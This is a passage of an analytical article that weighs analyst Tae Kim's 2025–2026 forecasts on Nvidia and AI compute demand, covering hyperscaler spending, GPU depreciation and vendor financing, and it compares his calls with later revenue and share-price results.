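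He regards OpenAI and Anthropic as most of the market, writing in Where's Your Ed At's *AI's Circular Psychosis* that they account for at least 75% of the AI revenue of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. He also cites bank estimates that AI makes up 26% of revenue at Amazon's cloud business and that at least 73% of this comes from the same two companies, which would make them about 19% of the business's total revenue. This is a serious problem for Kim's reply on free cash flow. If investors stopped funding OpenAI and Anthropic, the cloud growth that Kim counts on would slow just when the hyperscalers needed the cash. OpenAI expects to need a lot more money. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that it projected burning through $278 billion.

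In *The AI Compute Demand Story Is A Lie*, published on Where's Your Ed At, Zitron goes further and calls the demand "a mirage created by two companies". That is too strong, because both have paying customers. Kim put their combined annualized sales at roughly $120 billion in July. The Argument's reply to Zitron, *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, argues that the case for a bubble has to rest on revenue projections and that people can no longer claim companies aren't using AI. The $435 billion also doesn't all have to come from customers who rent compute. Meta, for example, uses its own chips to sell more advertising.

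Kim asked why the two companies' revenue couldn't reach $200 billion, $300 billion or $400 billion within a year or two, given that businesses spend about $6 trillion a year on IT and knowledge work. The size of a market is weak evidence of how much of it a seller will win. Even $400 billion would not cover Zitron's figure for compute, let alone the two companies' other expenses.

### The Hut 8 lease and Nvidia's other commitments

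In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was the tenant of a $50 billion data center in Texas that would use Nvidia's own chips. Kim told TBPN the headline had alarmed him until he read further. Hut 8, which disclosed the terms, said Nvidia had committed to a 15-year lease for a total of about $20 billion. The total would reach $50 billion only if Nvidia renewed the lease to 30 years.

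That is about $1.3 billion a year for the first 15 years and $2 billion a year after a renewal. The headline figure included $30 billion that Nvidia might never owe. Kim called the cost a "rounding error" beside annual sales running at $320 billion, and for this one lease he was right, since $1.3 billion is about 0.4% of those sales.

But an annual average makes any long commitment look small. Twenty such leases would cost about $27 billion a year, which Nvidia could easily pay while sales are booming, but they would commit it to $400 billion in total. It would still owe the rent if its sales fell by half. It could try to rent out the sites, as one of the hosts suggested, but tenants would probably be hard to find during a slump in chip sales.

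In August Nvidia also signed preliminary agreements with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, with an option to guarantee up to a quarter of it, or $125 billion. SiliconANGLE points out that Nvidia can decline to support a project it considers too risky, but concludes that if lenders need the guarantee, they do not yet trust the chips to hold their value. Its analysts thought such financing would make a collapse less likely in 2027 but more likely in 2030, because more data centers would eventually need customers.

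Kim denies that this kind of vendor financing is a sign of weak demand. He argues that renting out GPUs may be so profitable that young suppliers need capital to grow, and that Huang has made good investments before, such as CoreWeave. He also warned in December 2025 that Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI might never close. The planned $100 billion shrank to a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026), so this circular deal was smaller than critics had feared. Still, a good record in a boom offers limited reassurance, because Nvidia's stakes in its customers, like its guarantees, would cost it most in a slump.

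### How long a GPU keeps earning

Nvidia's customers and lenders also have to judge how long the chips will last. Suppose a company spends $60 billion on GPUs. It charges $10 billion a year against its profits if it expects to use them for six years, or $20 billion a year if it expects to use them for three. The longer estimate raises its reported profit by $10 billion a year for the first three years, although the company has spent the same amount of cash.

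Michael Burry argues that the hyperscalers have inflated their earnings in this way. Jordan Nanos of SemiAnalysis told TBPN that they had stretched the expected life of their equipment from between three and five years to as much as six, while Nvidia brings out new products every two to three years. According to DSHR's Blog (2025), Microsoft went from four years to six in 2022, Alphabet did the same in 2023, Amazon and Oracle went from five to six in 2024, and Meta went from five to five and a half in January 2025. Microsoft made its change before most of its AI spending, so it was probably not trying to hide the cost of AI. But a lifetime chosen for ordinary servers may be too long for GPUs. If so, the companies will also have to buy replacements sooner, which would reduce their cash as well as their reported profit.

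Kim told TBPN in March 2026 that depreciation was "totally not a problem right now". He said CoreWeave's GPUs were lasting five to six years at 90% to 95% of their original price, and that even six-year-old ones were sold out. He didn't name a chip. A machine-made summary of the interview, *Tae Kim*, applies the claim to the H100, which can't be right because Nvidia launched it in 2022. The A100, from 2020, was nearly six years old, and the V100, from 2017, was older. Robbins of CoreWeave has said both still earn well, according to The Information, and CoreWeave has since rented out A100s until 2029.

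This is evidence against a three-year life, at least for those chips. But CoreWeave has a strong interest in its GPUs lasting longer, since it borrows against them, and it found those customers during a shortage. The H100's rental price fell in 2024 and rose in 2026, which suggests that the price depends more on the supply of other chips than on the H100's age. Electricity matters too. McBee told Kim that powered buildings were CoreWeave's main bottleneck. If newer chips do more work with the same power, an operator short of power has good reason to discard old chips that still run once the newer ones are plentiful.

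Kim accepted that depreciation could become a problem if a glut developed in two or three years. Operators also have to find uses for far more recent chips than old ones. CoreWeave's first Blackwell systems arrived in 2025 and won't be six years old until 2031.

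## How his forecasts compare with later results

Kim has mostly been right about demand for chips, but his record on share prices depends heavily on the dates chosen. In July 2025 he told Barron's readers to hold on to Nvidia, which was then worth just over $4 trillion. Its quarterly revenue has since grown from $44.1 billion to $115.8 billion. But when Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, the shares stood at about $160. That valued the company at about $3.9 trillion, based on the roughly 24.2 billion shares implied by the profit and profit per share in its latest results. Readers who had followed Kim's advice for those sixteen months had gained only small dividends.

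### Forecasts of demand

| Date | Call | Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | DeepSeek will not lead to a glut of compute | Nvidia's quarterly revenue | Up from $44.1 billion to $115.8 billion in 18 months | Borne out |
| Dec. 2025 | "Bonkers" Blackwell sales for two to three quarters | Nvidia's revenue, starting from $57.0 billion | $81.6 billion after two quarters, $96.2 billion after three | Borne out |
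| Dec. 2025 | Google's TPU is an overstated threat | Nvidia's sales and market share | Sales doubled, but market share probably fell | Partly |
| March 2026 | A CPU shortage lasting years | CPU makers' forecasts and contracts | AMD nearly doubled its forecast for 2030 | Partly |
| March 2026 | Billions of dollars of Chinese orders for H200 chips | Nvidia's sales forecasts | November's forecast left out China | Not borne out so far |
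| July 2026 | Meta will raise capex in 2026 and 2027 | Meta's spending in both years | Neither year is over | Still open |
| July 2026 | Nvidia has the supply to double its revenue every year | Revenue in the year to January 2028 | Nvidia expects growth of about 75% | Still open |
| July 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic could reach $200–400 billion in a year or two | Combined annualized revenue by July 2028 | Roughly $130 billion in September 2026 | Still open |

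When Kim called Blackwell demand "bonkers", Nvidia had just reported revenue of $57.0 billion and forecast $65.0 billion for the next quarter.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's revenue | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | 22% |
| January 2026 | $68.1 billion | 20% |
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | 20% |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | 18% |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 20% |
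| January 2027 (forecast) | $130 billion | 12% |

Annual growth rose from 62% to 106% over those three quarters, according to Nvidia's *Quarterly Results* (2026). Kim gave no number for "bonkers", so the accuracy of his forecast is hard to judge. If the 22% growth had continued, revenue would have reached about $104 billion by July 2026, slightly more than Nvidia took in. Investors therefore learned little from his networking indicator that they could not have learned by extending the trend. But Kim was right to trust the trend when Burry and others were warning of a glut.

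Nvidia's latest forecast could be the first sign of a slowdown. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Forecasts $130 Billion in Fourth-Quarter Revenue, Plus or Minus 3%* (2026) points out that it covers an extra week. $130 billion over 14 weeks is only about 4% more per week than $115.8 billion over 13. Nvidia beat its previous forecast by 7%, and if it does that again, weekly sales will have grown by about 12%, still clearly less than in recent quarters.

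Nvidia does not seem to expect a lasting slowdown. It raised its growth outlook for fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, to about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). That would require growth of roughly 16% to 18% every quarter.

That outlook also bears on Kim's claim about doubling. With the latest forecast included, Nvidia's revenue nearly doubles in fiscal 2027, rising 96% to about $424 billion. Growth of 75% would take it to about $740 billion the year after, more than $100 billion short of another doubling. Kim may still be right about supply, but Nvidia also needs enough buyers. He told TBPN that Huang had said the chip industry had enough supply to double its revenue every year, and he inferred that Nvidia did too.

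Kim was too cautious about how soon Nvidia's sales would grow. In July he expected their annual pace to rise from $320 billion to between $400 billion and $500 billion "next year". It reached $463 billion in the quarter that ended in October of the same year.

Hyperscaler budgets have also grown, in line with his forecasts. At the start of 2025, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta planned to spend roughly $315 billion to $320 billion that year. According to Futuriom, their capex grew 60% in 2025, and Amazon's plan for 2026 was double its plan for 2025.

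Kim's July call on Meta relied mainly on leaked plans that had already been reported, so it would be weak evidence of his forecasting ability even if Meta does spend more. Reuters had quoted Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, telling staff that AI agents were progressing more slowly than he had expected, and investors feared that Meta would cut its spending. Kim replied that Reuters had since reported plans for a dramatic increase in both 2026 and 2027.

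Most of these successes depended on AI spending continuing to rise. If it had fallen, Kim would have been wrong that DeepSeek would cause no glut, that Blackwell would sell and that Nvidia would keep growing. He has made one big judgment and repeated it correctly several times, which is weaker evidence of skill than several independent successes.

### TPUs, CPUs and China

TBPN Digest reports that in December 2025 Kim argued few large buyers would switch to the tensor processing unit (TPU), an AI chip that Google designs and also offers to other companies. He said Amazon had its own chips and would not support a direct rival, and he did not expect Microsoft to buy TPUs either. He also said millions of programmers already knew CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, and cited a Morgan Stanley estimate that TPU shipments had fallen in 2025. He thought Meta might spend a few billion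 dollars on TPUs in 2027, but put that at less than 1% of Nvidia's expected revenue.

His figure for Meta still looks right, since Nvidia's outlook implies that 1% of its fiscal 2028 revenue would be more than $7 billion. Nvidia's data center sales also grew by 110% in the year to October 2026. But its market share may have fallen. Kim put it at 95% in December 2025 and Azhar put it at 85% in 2026, though they may not have counted the same chips. If they did, rivals' sales grew about sevenfold while Nvidia's doubled. Losing share would hurt Nvidia badly if the market stopped growing, but it does little harm while the market doubles every year.

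Kim's CPU forecast is the most impressive of the three. In March 2026 he told TBPN that a "massive CPU shortage" was not yet the consensus view. He said Dell, AMD and Intel's finance chief were talking about hyperscalers signing supply contracts for three to five years. By July, AMD had raised its three-month-old forecast for the 2030 market in CPUs for agents from $120 billion to $220 billion. Kim said CPU makers' shares had doubled since March, even after a sharp fall in July.

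This went beyond general optimism about AI, because someone who had bought Nvidia in March would have made 5% to 10%. However, AMD sells CPUs, and its forecast for 2030 is not the same as orders. Whether the shortage will last for years is also unknown.

Kim did worse on China. In December 2025 he gave even odds that the Chinese market would reopen to Nvidia within twelve months, which no single outcome could prove wrong. By March he was much more confident. After Huang said that both governments had approved licenses, Kim concluded that "we're going to see billions of dollars of H200 orders". But in November Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter excluded sales of data center compute to China. Some orders may have come earlier in the year, but the company was evidently not counting on more. Relying on a chip executive's account of demand seems to have misled Kim.

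### Forecasts of share prices

| Date | Call | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Nvidia's business is weakening | Shares then fell by 50% | Borne out |
| Dec. 2023 | Nvidia, Vertiv and Super Micro are the best AI hardware shares | Nvidia still at more than three times its starting price in November 2026; large gains in the other two, by Kim's account | Borne out |
| July 2025 | Nvidia could reach $5 trillion | It did in October 2025, but was worth $3.9 trillion in November 2026 | Borne out |
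| March 2026 | Nvidia's fall is another passing scare | Up 5–10% by late July, but the gain was gone by November 12 | Partly |
| Nov. 2026 | At $160, Nvidia is "extremely undervalued" | Results five days later beat forecasts | Still open |

A share price depends on what a company earns and on how much investors will pay for those earnings. Kim's evidence is nearly all about a company's business. Nvidia's market value fell from about 23 times its annual pace of sales in July 2025 to about 8 times in November 2026, which canceled the entire effect of sales growth on its market value. Kim's explanation is that the shares had become far too cheap. Another possible explanation is that investors in 2025 had already paid for the growth that followed, and by late 2026 doubted it would last.

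The same thing happened on a smaller scale between his two TBPN appearances in 2026. Nvidia's latest reported quarterly revenue rose by about 20% between March 30 and July 29, but its shares rose by only 5% to 10%. Kim blamed the war with Iran, hedge funds and small investors unwinding their bets after a steep rise, and alarming headlines. One, from the Wall Street Journal, was about talks over Nvidia and OpenAI possibly guaranteeing up to $250 billion for the Japanese investor SoftBank.

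The war can't be the whole explanation. *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the PHLX index of chip shares fell 12% in two sessions in early July while the Dow Jones index reached a record. A war scare should have hurt both, but investors were moving from chips into software. Chip shares were still falling on July 17, according to ABC News' *What to know about the AI chip stock selloff* (2026).

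Investors had also become more selective about chip companies. Kim said that makers of CPUs and of the fast memory that sits beside a GPU had roughly doubled in value since March, while Nvidia's value had barely changed. Buyers of those shares evidently still expected spending on data centers to continue, but they seem to have thought more of the next round would go to companies other than Nvidia. Kim's evidence of CPU and memory shortages may have encouraged that view, because companies that sell scarce parts can raise their prices, and Nvidia has to buy memory from other companies.

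### The sell-off in the autumn of 2026

A harder test of the July forecasts came on October 8, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion at the end of September. Investors had been assuming about $70 billion, according to Hermes (2026) in *The $20 Billion Whereabouts*. AI shares fell at once, according to Wheatley (2026) in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*.

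Felix's *Cashing Out on Chips* (2026) adds other causes: US inflation, higher borrowing costs for a heavily indebted industry, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT's claim of a breakthrough in chip design. The Nasdaq index fell almost 6% between October 6 and October 22. The PHLX chip index lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

Nvidia's shares fell further because Jensen Huang resigned as CEO. Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026) describes shock waves across an industry that he had "helped bankroll". Oreskovic's *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (2026) reports that by November 17 the shares had dropped more than 36% in a month. That afternoon Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, while analysts had expected $109 billion. Phillips's *Nvidia's First Report Without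 Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that the shares rose only 2.3% in after-hours trading.

Nvidia's sales kept growing through the worst of the sell-off, as Kim had said they would. In his post on the day of the resignation, he predicted that growth would probably stay robust the next year even if forecasts took "a big haircut". Nvidia's growth outlook was then 70%, and the company raised it five days later. But Kim was responding to the fear that Nvidia would fail without Huang, and he did not mention OpenAI's revenue, which was a more serious problem for his July argument.

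His July forecast for OpenAI and Anthropic started from about $120 billion. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion in its November securities filing, an annual rate of $68 billion. Revenue was growing by 47% a quarter, so by the end of September the annual rate must have been about a fifth higher, near $82 billion. Adding nearly $50 billion for OpenAI gives a combined rate of roughly $130 billion.

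That is not far above Kim's July figure, so either growth had slowed or his starting point was too high. The two companies can still reach the low end of his range. They need to grow by about 27% a year to get from $130 billion to $200 billion by July 2028, and by about 85% a year to reach $400 billion.

OpenAI may not contribute much of that growth. Forlini's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (2026) reported on the slowdown in December. The Next Investment's *오픈AI 매출 두 달째 제자리…AI 버블 귀환인가, 성장통인가?* (2026), a post on a Korean investing blog, said revenue had stayed at $50 billion for a second month. If OpenAI stayed there, Anthropic would have to reach $150 billion by itself for even the low end of Kim's forecast to be right.

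Anthropic's growth had slowed too, from 144% in the second quarter, and it made an operating loss in the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for compute. These contracts support Kim's claim of a shortage, since a company with cheaper options would not sign them. But one of the most important customers for compute was not yet covering its costs, even with revenue twelve times that of a year earlier.

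### The record he advertises

On his newsletter's introductory page, Kim writes that he has published lists of stock picks in six different years and that every list "soundly crushed the stock market". He gives returns for only one, the Barron's cover story of December 1, 2023. He says Nvidia's shares had more than quadrupled since then, and those of Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centers, had more than quintupled. Shares of Super Micro, a server maker, nearly tripled within months, and he then told readers to take their profits.

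These are excellent results, and picking AI hardware in 2023 took judgment. But the starting date helps a great deal. At $160, Nvidia's shares cost more than three times as much as in December 2023, slightly less than in July 2025, and more than a third less than in mid-October 2026. By then the claim that they had quadrupled was also out of date. Kim compares his picks with the whole stock market, although all three companies sold hardware for AI data centers. A comparison with other chip and data center shares would better show whether he picked good companies or only the right industry.

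Kim also chose which calls to mention. In July he told TBPN that he had made a bullish call on CPUs, memory and Nvidia in March. In the March interview he argued for CPUs and Nvidia at length, but mentioned memory mainly as something Huang had secured for Nvidia and as a coming improvement in chip design. He may well have recommended memory shares elsewhere, since one subscriber thanks him for explaining why memory would be different this time.

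His failures are harder to find, partly because testimonials from readers who lost money don't get published. In March 2026 he admitted that every time Meta starts falling apart, "I say it looks cheap and then it goes down another ..." He still thought Meta's advertising business was as strong as ever but, as with Nvidia, his readers could lose money even if he was right about the company.

His 2022 warning about Nvidia is the best evidence that he isn't always bullish. He said the company already had too many unsold chips and was about to lose a source of demand. People had been buying gaming GPUs to earn Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, by doing the calculations that secured its network. Ethereum was about to switch to proof of stake, a system that doesn't need those calculations.

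He lists other bearish successes. He called on Intel to cut its dividend before its shares fell 50%, and he criticized the projections of the space tourism company Virgin Galactic before its shares lost 99%. None of these was a bet against the AI boom, but Kim turned bearish on Nvidia in 2022 when he saw unsold chips piling up and a group of buyers about to leave.
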